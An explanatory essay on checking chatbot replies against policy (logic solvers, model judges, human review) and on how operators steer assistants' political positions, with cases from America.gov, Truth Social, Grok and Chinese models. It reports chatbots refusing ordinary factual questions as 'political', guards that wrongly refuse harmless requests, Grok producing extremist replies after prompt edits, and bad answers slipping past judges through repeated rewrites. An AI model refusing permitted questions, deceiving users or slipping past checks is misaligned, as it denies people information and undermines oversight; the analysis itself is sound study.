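1. A language model turns the policy document into variables, such as whether a fare is promotional, and rules that connect them. Staff can inspect, test and correct the result.
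2. When the assistant drafts a reply, three language models separately translate the question and reply into facts $P$ and a conclusion $C$.
3. A solver, which is a program that tests logical statements, compares the three translations. By default, the check goes on only if all three agree.
4. The solver then tests the conclusion against the policy's rules $M$.

The reply is valid if $M\land P\models C$, which means the conclusion is true in every situation that fits the rules and the facts. It is invalid if the conclusion is false in all of them. If the conclusion is true in some and false in others, the solver produces an example of each. This happens with "You qualify for a refund" when nobody has established which fare the passenger bought.

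The check can give wrong results if the policy is translated into logic incorrectly. Ryanair's refund policy begins by ruling out refunds for people who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and gives exceptions later. The automatic translation didn't treat these as exceptions, so the check rejected a correct reply about a passenger who had been denied boarding. People also had to decide what the policy meant where it was unclear, such as whether someone who took a flight despite a five-hour delay can still get a refund.

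A valid result also covers only what the variables capture. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who wants to hand in homework late with a fake doctor's note. The check may approve the late homework if no variable records whether the note is genuine.

### What the 99 percent means

AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses" in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026), without defining the figure. An and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at Amazon, report 99.4 percent for a measure they call soundness:

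$$1-\frac{\text{bad answers approved}}{\text{all answers checked}}=1-\frac{10}{1689}=0.994$$

A check that approves nothing scores a perfect 1. This one approved only 169 of 1,131 good answers (14.9 percent), which is fairly close to approving nothing. Its accuracy in the ordinary sense was 42.4 percent. The table compares it with other checks on the same answers.

| Check | Good answers approved, of 1,131 | Bad answers approved, of 558 | Bad share of approvals |
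|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Logic, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| One judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 400 | 35 | 8.0% |
| The same judge with extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |
| Three judges must agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% |
| MiniCheck, a claim checker | 954 | 195 | 17.0% |

This test was hard because the questions contained many conditions and nobody had corrected the logic rules. The researchers made many of the bad answers by removing or reversing a condition, so real errors may be easier or harder to catch. After people spent several hours correcting the rules for Ryanair's policy, the check approved 20 of 44 good answers, up from 11, and none of the 18 bad ones, down from 2. Only about a third of those tests were kept separate from the correction work.

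Amazon defends the low approval rate by arguing that a wrong approval does much more harm than a referral to staff. That is reasonable for mortgage terms, but an airline that referred 85 percent of its correct refund replies to staff would have little use for the assistant.

*PL-Guard* (2026), a research system that also uses a model to read the reply and logic rules to make the decision, shows a milder version of the trade-off. On a safety test, the assistant complied with 0.5 percent of unsafe requests with PL-Guard, compared with 6.0 percent with a judge. But it wrongly refused 14.4 percent of harmless requests with PL-Guard, compared with 5.2 percent with the judge.

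*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that if no procedure can always determine whether a text breaks a policy, any check that never lets a violation through must also block infinitely many permitted texts. "Never send code that would run forever" is such a policy. Refund deadlines are much simpler, so an airline's difficulties in checking replies about them come from interpreting language, not from this theorem.

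### After a failed check

Amazon's check only reports what it finds, so the operator's own code has to act on the result. The simplest response is to block the draft and apologise. Sending the approved refund paragraph instead is more useful, as long as the software has identified the subject correctly.

Deleting only the failed claims is risky because it can change the meaning of the remaining text. Suppose the checker has no booking record, so it deletes "Because we cancelled your flight more than 14 days ahead" from the refund reply but passes "we will refund the booking fee". The passenger then reads a promise of a refund without the condition it depends on.

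The software can also return the draft to the model with the reasons it failed. An and colleagues tried this on policies from six businesses, and the share of answers that passed the logic check rose from 9 to 46 percent after three rounds. But repeated attempts give a bad answer more chances to get through. If a check misses 10 percent of bad drafts and the model writes ten bad drafts, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65 percent.

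The researchers saw this happen with 14 questions that the source documents could not answer. After up to ten rewrites, a single judge had approved answers to all 14. A panel of three judges who had to agree approved answers to 9, and the logic check approved an answer to 1. An operator should therefore allow only one or two rewrites before sending fixed text or passing the question to staff.

Rewriting cannot fix errors that the check misses. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the check missed 203 answers that people had marked as containing unsupported material, so those answers never reached the repair step. The automatic judges' ratings of the repaired answers also agreed poorly with one another, which makes it hard to tell how well the repairs worked.

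### The schizophrenia chatbot

An early experiment combined several of these responses. In *Prompt Engineering a Schizophrenia Chatbot*, Waaler, Hussain and colleagues (2024) built a GPT-4 chatbot to explain a 12,000-word manual for people with schizophrenia. The chatbot was allowed to add basic, uncontroversial facts only if it said they weren't in the manual and told the user to verify them.

GPT-3.5 screened each draft, and GPT-4 reviewed any that it flagged. If GPT-4 confirmed a violation, the chatbot received a warning for its later replies, and in serious cases another copy of the model rewrote the draft. To test this system, the researchers had GPT-4 play users who coaxed the chatbot into giving advice on diet, social life or activism. Each conversation started at a point where the chatbot had already begun to drift.

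Three people scored the replies. With the checks on, 29 of 36 followed the rules, compared with 3 of 36 with the checks off. The paper's abstract gives 67.0 and 8.7 percent instead, without explaining the difference. The warnings seem to have helped the chatbot recover from violations, because without checks one violation tended to lead to more.

Six replies still got the lowest possible score. The researchers attribute this partly to rules that left room for interpretation. The manual discusses stigma, for example, and the judges sometimes accepted advice to start a social media campaign against it as something the manual implied. The design may also have missed some violations, because GPT-4 checked only drafts that GPT-3.5 had flagged. If each model independently catches 90 percent of violations, both catch only 81 percent.

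The checks did not seem to flag too many replies to ordinary questions. They flagged two of ten, and most of the raters agreed with both criticisms. But the researchers had tuned the judges on situations similar to those in the test, and no patients took part.

### Why most stopped replies may be fine

Suppose an airline's assistant drafts 100,000 replies, of which 3 percent are unapproved. The check catches 90 percent of those and wrongly stops 5 percent of the good ones.

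| | Stopped | Shown to users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved replies | 2,700 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Good replies | 4,850 | 92,150 | 97,000 |
| Total | 7,550 | 92,450 | 100,000 |

The check cuts the share of unapproved replies that users see from 3 percent to 0.3 percent. But only 2,700 of the 7,550 replies it stops, or 36 percent, are unapproved. Approved replies are so much more common that the check stops more of them than unapproved ones, even though it catches most unapproved replies and stops only a small percentage of approved ones.

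As the assistant improves, a smaller share of the replies the check stops should have been stopped. If only 0.5 percent of the assistant's drafts are unapproved, the same check lets just 50 of them through, but only 8 percent of the replies it stops are unapproved.

Real checks can do worse than the one in this example. Chen and colleagues' published results on RAGTruth imply that their judge wrongly flagged about a fifth of the good answers. At that rate, it would stop roughly 20,000 of the airline's good replies, and only about one in nine stopped replies would be bad. At the rates in its hard test, Amazon's logic check would let through only about 54 unapproved replies, but it would also stop about 82,500 of the 97,000 good ones.

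### Approval by a person

Staff can review the stopped replies, or every reply if there are few enough. Reviewing the 7,550 stopped replies in the example would take about 250 hours at two minutes each. Nearly two in three would be fine, and a reviewer who has just approved a long run of replies may well approve the next one too quickly.

People also make many mistakes at this task, even when they concentrate. Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators over two rounds to compare answers with source documents, and each was right only about 77 percent of the time. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89 percent of the time. Similarly, FINRA often found that messages approved by qualified supervisors at American brokers were noncompliant.

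Human approval works best for replies that are valuable and can wait, such as a written decision on a disputed refund. The reviewer should see the relevant policy passage next to the draft, with the doubtful claim marked, so that she doesn't have to search the whole policy.

### Checkers that share the writer's mistakes

If two checks each miss 10 percent of bad replies and their misses are independent, only 1 percent of them get past both. In the airline example, that would leave 30 unapproved replies instead of 300. But blocking every reply that either check flags would also block nearly 10 percent of the good ones.

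A model that checks replies tends to miss the same mistakes that a similar model makes when writing them, because both learned from much of the same text. If the writing model wrongly gives an airline's baggage limit as 23 kg because most airlines allow that much, the checking model may accept the figure for the same reason. Asking the writing model to answer again has the same weakness, because it reveals only mistakes that vary between attempts.

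Chen and colleagues' results show how much two judges' mistakes can overlap. They scored one version of their judge against labels from another, apparently the same model with a slightly different prompt. Each matched human labels about 75 percent of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, the two versions would have agreed on about 62 percent of the answers, but they agreed on 93 percent. An operator that tests its checker against another model's verdicts could therefore report 93 percent accuracy for a checker that is right only about 75 percent of the time.

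Adding more judges also helped little in Amazon's test. A single judge approved 35 of the 558 bad answers, and three judges who all had to agree still approved 30. If the judges' mistakes were independent, all three would almost never approve the same bad answer. Some answers are probably hard for any reader, so similar training may not be the only reason the judges make the same mistakes.

Comparing three logical translations worked better and cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10. Much of this drop came from approving fewer answers overall, since approvals of good answers also fell by almost half. But the share of approvals that were wrong also fell, from 7.8 to 5.6 percent, while for the judges it hardly changed. Checking drafts against evidence that the writing model can't influence would probably help more. For example, code can compare the refund amount in the draft with the one in the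 booking system, and the result doesn't depend on how plausible a wrong amount sounds.

### Checking while the user reads

Most assistants show a reply as the model writes it, so the user can start reading after about a second. Checking the whole reply first prevents this. Amazon's logic check needs the complete text and takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, which could more than double the wait on a service as slow as GOV.UK Chat.

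The software can instead hold back one sentence at a time and release each after a quick check. That works for insults and banned topics, but the meaning of a sentence can depend on the next one. "We will refund your ticket" is wrong for many passengers on its own, but may be right when followed by "if you bought a flexible fare". A strict check would block the first sentence before the model had written the condition, and a lenient one would release it even if the model then never wrote the condition.

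An assistant can also show everything immediately and delete the reply if a check fails, as some do with politically sensitive answers. But the passenger may have read the promise of a refund and taken a screenshot before the reply is deleted.

An airline can avoid much of the conflict between speed and checking by delaying only high-stakes replies. Its assistant could stream an answer about seat colours but hold one about refunds until the check finishes, showing a short fixed message such as "I'm checking the refund rules" to explain the wait.

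## Keeping the assistant to the operator's position

An output check that compares a draft with approved documents will pass a reply that embarrasses the operator if the documents support it. Whoever approved the documents probably judged each one separately to be accurate or official, without asking what a reader would conclude from all of them together. An operator that wants its assistant to take a side therefore needs some other control.

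### Why approved documents don't settle the position

Suppose an airline's press page describes its refunds as fast, but a performance report on the same website gives an average wait of 34 days. A passenger asks whether refunds are fast. The search returns both pages, and the assistant replies that the airline calls its refunds fast but takes 34 days on average to pay them. The reply is accurate and supported by both pages, but the airline's press office would strongly object to it.

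Governments have more of these conflicts than airlines because they pay statisticians, auditors and scientists to publish their findings, whatever the results. Government websites also keep pages written under earlier leaders who had different policies.

A single document can support two positions. If food prices stood at 100 two years ago, 103 last year and 105 today, the yearly rise has slowed from 3 percent to 1.9 percent. A minister can truthfully say that food inflation has come down. If a user asks whether food prices have come down, the assistant can also truthfully answer that they have gone up. Even if the operator has approved the table of prices, the model determines which statement the user reads, and its answer usually follows the wording of the question.

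### America.gov on 29 September 2026

On the morning of Tuesday 29 September, President Donald Trump launched America.gov, a chatbot meant to give Americans one entrance to federal services. The White House's National Design Studio built it, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, runs it. Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*, reports that the chatbot answers from about 29,000 government websites, links to the pages behind each answer, and runs on two models, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok.

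The site gives "official government sources" as the basis for its answers, which often contradicted the president. According to ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), when Associated Press reporters asked about the 2020 election, which Trump falsely says he won, the chatbot replied that official sources did not show enough fraud to change the outcome. It also attributed recent warming largely to human emissions and called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense, a name Trump had ordered replaced with Department of War.

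The journalist Judd Legum tested the chatbot on the president's claims and reported the results in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (2026). Two days after Trump said that groceries had become much cheaper, the chatbot answered on Tuesday morning that official grocery prices "have not fallen sharply since January 2025", and supplied the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. In response to Trump's claim that tens of thousands of farms went bankrupt under Joe Biden, it cited 139 farm bankruptcies in 2023 under the relevant chapter of the law. That figure is for one year and one kind of bankruptcy, so it doesn't by itself cover the whole claim, though the gap is very large.

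The refusals began while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When the Associated Press asked about the 2020 election again, the chatbot replied that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same response when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies, both matters of public record. By the afternoon it also refused Legum's question about grocery prices. Legum writes that it was answering such questions again by the evening.

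### Different replies on 30 September

On Wednesday the replies depended on who asked. At about 9:15 a.m., Avery Lotz, a reporter at Axios, asked who won the 2020 election, and the assistant replied, "I do not provide political commentary, including election results." An editor in New Jersey also got refusals, but the assistant told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won by 306 electoral votes to 232. In Florida, rewording the question sometimes changed the response. By the time *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (Lotz, 2026) came out that afternoon, Lotz was getting answers much like those from just after the launch.

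The chatbot's answers about inflation were also inconsistent. Daniel Dale, CNN's fact checker, wrote on Wednesday that it no longer answered whether Trump had inherited the worst inflation in history, according to Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026). The news agency AFP asked a similar question that day and got a flat "No", with a reference to the official price index. AFP's report, in The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), adds that the chatbot did refuse to discuss fraud in 2020. Dale and AFP may have worded their questions differently or asked them hours apart.

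It is an inference that somebody in the administration ordered the refusals, and the coverage varied in how clearly it marked this. Dale wrote that the administration "appears to have changed" the chatbot. Legum wrote in a subtitle that it "was censored". Fortune ran the Associated Press article (Weissert, 2026, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*) under a headline saying that the White House made the chatbot stop answering, although the article doesn't establish who did it. AFP reported that it was unclear whether the administration had changed any settings. The White House said only that America.gov would "continue to be updated" to provide accurate information, which neither confirms nor denies a change.

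### What could have caused the refusals

The simplest explanation is that someone edited the instructions. The timing supports this: the chatbot answered the election question and then refused it during a single event, just as reporters were publicising its answers. It also began treating several subjects as "political" at about the same time. But a single edit doesn't explain why people in Arkansas and New Jersey got different replies the next morning, or why the chatbot twice went back to answering. The operator would have had to edit the instructions repeatedly or run two versions side by side.

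David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the government's personnel office, suggested a more innocent explanation to Lotz. Some factual questions may be borderline cases of what the model treats as too political, so that chance decides whether it answers or refuses. If the probability of refusal is 50 percent, two reporters who each ask once will get different results half the time, even if nobody changes the settings. This explains Wednesday morning well, but the start of the refusals less well, because a question that had always been borderline should have drawn some refusals from the beginning. Perhaps it did, and the first reporters happened to get answers or published only those.

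Nesting also pointed to the two models, which may treat the same question differently. Developers can build in their own refusals. According to Afyon News' *Microsoft, Google and Amazon chatbots cant say who won the 2020 election*, in 2024 Google's Gemini responded to questions about the 2020 result by saying it was still learning how to answer, Microsoft's Copilot also declined, and ChatGPT answered accurately. If America.gov sent some users to Gemini and others to Grok, their replies could differ for reasons unrelated to the White House. Nobody outside has shown how the site divides questions between the two models, or whether the current Gemini still declines these questions.

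Finally, the site may reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. After the instructions changed, some people would keep getting the old answer until it expired, while those who worded the question differently would get a new one. If the assistant happened to refuse the first person who asked after an answer expired, everyone who sent the same question in the next two hours might get that refusal too, though storage would not have caused the original refusal.

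These explanations are compatible. If someone added the line "Do not provide political commentary" on Tuesday, the refusal rate for "Who won the 2020 election?" might have jumped from nearly zero to 50 percent, and chance, the use of two models, and stored replies would then make the results vary. Given the timing, this is the most likely account of the two days, but the evidence is circumstantial and does not establish the motive. A team might have written that line to keep a benefits website out of party politics or to protect the president.

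Asking one question repeatedly would have helped show whether the refusals were due to chance. If the true refusal rate is 50 percent, ten fresh attempts will all end in refusal only about once in a thousand times, so ten straight refusals would point to another cause. The tester would have to vary the wording slightly to avoid stored replies. Asking the chatbot about its instructions helps much less. Lotz got the reply that it couldn't share them, and a model's account of its own instructions may be wrong. The GSA did not immediately answer her questions about the safeguards.

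### Refusing a topic

Whoever caused the refusals, they show that banning political questions lets an operator stop the assistant from contradicting the president, but doesn't make the assistant agree with him. A user who reads "I do not provide political commentary" learns nothing false and may well look for the answer elsewhere.

The drawback is that "political" doesn't refer to a fixed set of subjects. Grocery prices are an official statistic, but they become political when a president makes a claim about them. A rule against discussing election results would exclude official information from a site meant to provide it. A narrower rule, such as a ban on opinions about candidates, would allow the assistant to give the certified result but also to contradict the president. A rule broad enough to prevent that would have to cover almost anything he might mention in a speech, including drug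 prices, vaccines and farm bankruptcies, all of which people have ordinary reasons to ask a government about.

Refusals can also attract the attention they are meant to avoid. If a refusal replaces an answer the assistant has already given, thousands of people can compare the two.

### Choosing friendlier sources: Truth Social

An operator can change which documents the assistant draws on instead of blocking a question. Truth Social, Trump's social network, launched a public test of Truth Search AI on 6 August 2025. Perplexity, which makes a search engine that writes answers, supplied the technology. Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025) reported that users might get results from only a narrow set of outlets that typically support Trump. Perplexity confirmed that Truth Social used its "source selection" feature, according to Particle.news'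 *Truth Social’s AI Chatbot Challenges Trump Claims and Clouds Its Sources*.

The assistant contradicted Trump anyway. On the Monday after the launch, he declared a public safety emergency in Washington because of "out-of-control crime". The Daily Beast found that Truth Search AI, when asked whether crime there was out of control, answered that official data showed it falling in 2024 and 2025. Many of the sources it cited were conservative outlets such as Fox News, Newsmax and the Washington Examiner. Newstalk ZB reported that, when asked to name the best president, it cited polls in which Barack Obama was the most popular living president, and linked to Fox News. It sometimes agreed with Trump, for instance on the importance of AI, but in a test by the news site The Bulwark that November, it still rejected his claims about tariffs, grocery prices and the 2020 election.

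Axios also compared Truth Search AI with Perplexity's public service. According to Particle.news, the answers were broadly the same, but the citations differed, and Truth Search AI's often led to Fox News. This is about as close to an experiment as the public evidence gets, because it compares one company's technology with and without the operator's choice of sources. That choice seems to have changed the citations but not much in the answers.

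One reason is that partisan outlets report many ordinary facts. A conservative newspaper that favours a crackdown on crime may still print the police figures, and a model searching for evidence on the crime trend will find them. The model also uses its own knowledge to answer every question, whatever documents it retrieves.

Reporters mostly asked about claims with well-documented answers, where friendly and hostile sources agree on the facts. Source selection might influence answers more on questions like whether a tariff is worth its cost, since the sources determine which arguments the model finds. Truth Social may also have wanted links its users would trust, without expecting the answers to follow Trump's line.

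### Telling the model what attitude to take: Grok

An operator can use the system prompt to describe the attitude it wants the assistant to take. Musk's company xAI, which both developed and operated Grok, tried this in 2025. The Daily Beast noted that Musk had publicly announced changes to Grok after it gave answers he disagreed with.

In July 2025 Grok posted racist and antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI later removed an instruction to be "politically incorrect", according to Government Executive's *Trump’s nutrition website directs users to Elon Musk’s Grok*. xAI blamed an update that told Grok not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media" or be too afraid to offend, and conceded that the update had made Grok prone to repeating extremist views.

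Telling Grok not to be afraid to offend could produce antisemitic replies even though the instruction didn't ask for them. An instruction raises the probability of every kind of text that tends to go with it. In a model's training data, writers who say they aren't afraid to offend include comedians and columnists but also many bigots, and the instruction doesn't specify which of them to resemble. According to xAI, another line told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering, so hateful threads made its replies more hateful.

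A specific instruction can also misfire if the model applies it where it is irrelevant. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa under posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said an unauthorised change had directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company began publishing Grok's system prompts afterwards.

Instructions about attitude can change what a model asserts. *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (The New York Times, 2025) compared versions of Grok on 41 political questions. One version named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic, and the next version named low fertility. By 11 July, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, which Musk presumably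 did not intend.

An operator with firm views on twenty questions would therefore have to test all twenty after each change of wording, and then test a few hundred others to see which other answers had changed.

Choosing a model from a sympathetic owner evidently does not guarantee sympathetic answers. After the July episode, a planned partnership between xAI and the GSA fell through, but that autumn the GSA signed an agreement offering Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents each. In February 2026 a government nutrition website sent visitors to the public version of Grok, whose instructions the government apparently did not control. When a reporter asked Grok why it was there, it replied that the recommendation "subtly boosts an administration-friendly company".

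### Training and filters in China

Chinese providers combine several methods to control what their assistants say, under pressure from the law. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. They require output to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites the overthrow of the state, encourages separatism or harms the country's image. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it and correct the problem, for example by training the model further. The measures also require providers to make their output more accurate, but don't specify what to do when accuracy conflicts with the required values.

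A technical standard known as TC260-003, published in 2024, turned these duties into tests that a provider can pass or fail. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in 2025. The 2024 document sets these thresholds:

| What the test measures | Questions the provider must hold | Questions drawn for a test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
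| Whether the model refuses what it should | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers what it should | At least 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third test matters most for keeping an assistant to a position. Its questions have to cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, among other subjects, so a provider can't pass simply by making its assistant refuse every question about China. The assistant's answers on these subjects are then assessed under the first test. A model could still pass after answering 15 of 300 questions it should have refused, so providers have good reason to add filters.

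Users saw one of those filters at work in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became popular abroad. When asked about subjects such as free speech in China, it sometimes wrote several fairly frank sentences, then deleted them and suggested talking about something else. The model wrote the text, and a separate check removed it. This kind of control doesn't change the model's position, and it briefly shows the user what the operator wanted to hide.

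Training acts earlier than a filter does, and unlike a filter it changes the model itself. The developer collects questions on a subject, writes or selects answers that express the desired position, and adjusts the model's parameters to make such answers more likely. It can train refusals the same way.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36 percent and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, compared with less than 3 percent for OpenAI's and Meta's models. When the Chinese models answered, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate. The gap remained when the researchers asked in English, which suggests that the cause isn't only the Chinese-language text the models learned from.

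Inaccurate answers are hard to interpret, though. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. A developer promoting the official position would be unlikely to choose that claim. The model may have guessed because it had seen too little about Liu, since Chinese websites delete material about him. If so, removing documents changed what the model asserted, but it produced a random error instead of the official position.

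### What remains when the model runs elsewhere

DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so anyone can run them without its app. A model run this way keeps the effects of its training but avoids the filter that deletes replies, which is part of DeepSeek's own service.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected questions that DeepSeek's R1 model refused and other models answered, and found that the refusals came from the model itself. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, ran DeepSeek's models on its own servers and reported that they repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested. The center has an interest in the comparison, since the US government regards DeepSeek as a rival, but using its own servers rules out DeepSeek's filters as the cause.

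A company that builds its assistant on such a model can thus inherit a position it never chose. If customers ask only about refunds, the company's documents and system prompt may keep that position from showing for years.

Further training can remove much of this trained censorship. In February 2025 Perplexity, which also supplied Truth Social's search, released a version of R1 retrained on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 censored topics. It reported that the new version answered questions on those topics and kept its ability to reason. Developers have since replaced the models covered in these studies, so the percentages are weak evidence about the Chinese models available now. The difference between a filter and a trained habit still applies.

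Training is an awkward way for most operators to keep an assistant to their position. They need access to the model's parameters or a developer that offers custom training, and they must repeat the work when they change models. A government that changes its policy can edit a prompt the same day, but a retrained model may need weeks of testing. Training is better suited to a lasting position, such as a charity's refusal to recommend diets, than to one that changes with events.

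### Changing the assertion or only silencing it

| Method | Effect on what the assistant asserts | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a topic | None; the user gets no answer | Refuses ordinary factual questions, or misses reworded ones |
| Deleting a finished reply | None; the user may already have read it | Reveals what the operator wanted to hide |
| Choosing sources | Small on well-documented facts, probably larger on disputed judgments | Friendly sources confirm the unwelcome fact |
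| Instructing an attitude | Large | Changes answers on subjects nobody had in mind |
| Instructing one claim | Large on that subject | Brings the claim up where it doesn't belong |
| Training | Large, and stays with the model | Goes out of date, or passes to operators who didn't choose it |
| Sending a stored statement | Complete for that reply | The software doesn't recognise the question |

Stored statements deserve more attention than they get in these disputes. An operator that knows its position on a question can write it down and have code send it word for word. A government could add its view to the record: "The certified result was Biden 306, Trump 232. The President disputes it." The user can then tell the fact from the government's position.

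This doesn't work for a position that the operator would rather not state. Suppose a White House wants an assistant to imply that grocery prices have fallen, without printing a sentence that newspapers can check. It needs the model to be vague on its behalf, and developers' rules against deceiving users may prevent this, to the extent that the model follows them.

### Whose voice is it?

It is reasonable for an operator to have its assistant present the operator's own position. Nobody expects an airline's assistant to recommend a competitor, or a political party's to give its opponents equal time. An elected government is likewise entitled to explain and defend its policies. There is also a reasonable case for keeping politics off a benefits website altogether, just as many countries expect their civil servants to be politically neutral. Someone who wants to enrol in Medicare, the health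 insurance programme for older Americans, gains nothing from hearing a chatbot's unprompted opinion of the president.

The operator's claim to control the assistant's position is weaker when the assistant presents itself as a neutral guide to official information. America.gov offered answers from government sources, so a reader would reasonably take a reply about prices as the statisticians' finding. If the operator has slanted the reply, it gains credibility from statisticians who don't hold that view. A refusal does much less damage, but a user can't tell whether the assistant refused because the government has no data, the question is off limits, or the true answer was inconvenient.

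America.gov's users may also have no alternative, because from early 2027 the site is due to handle forms, applications and renewals.

Lotz writes that instructions the public can't see now shape statements carrying the government's authority. Publishing them would be a modest remedy, and a dated list of changes would be even more useful. If America.gov had published such a list, anyone could have checked whether an edit preceded the first refusal on 29 September. The usual objection, that publishing instructions helps people get around them, has some force for rules against fraud but little for a rule about which political questions to refuse. A published prompt still wouldn't show anything about training, filters or how a site divides questions between two models.

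American procurement rules are aimed more at suppliers than at the government. In the week of the launch, the GSA issued a contract clause for AI purchases, which became mandatory on 19 October. It requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and to acknowledge uncertainty (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). It also reserves the government's right to evaluate models for "unsolicited ideological content". Earlier drafts relied more heavily on the "unbiased AI principles" required by a 2025 executive order. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, called that requirement technically and contractually unworkable.

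Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, thinks the final version is much less open to abuse, but told Will that an official could still use it to "force the hand of a vendor". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that "ideological content" means different things to different people. On a plain reading, the word "unsolicited" should protect an answer about who won in 2020, because the user asked for it. It would give less protection to an assistant that corrects a false premise without being asked, as America.gov did when it mentioned Herbert Hoover and John F. Kennedy in an answer about the president's salary.
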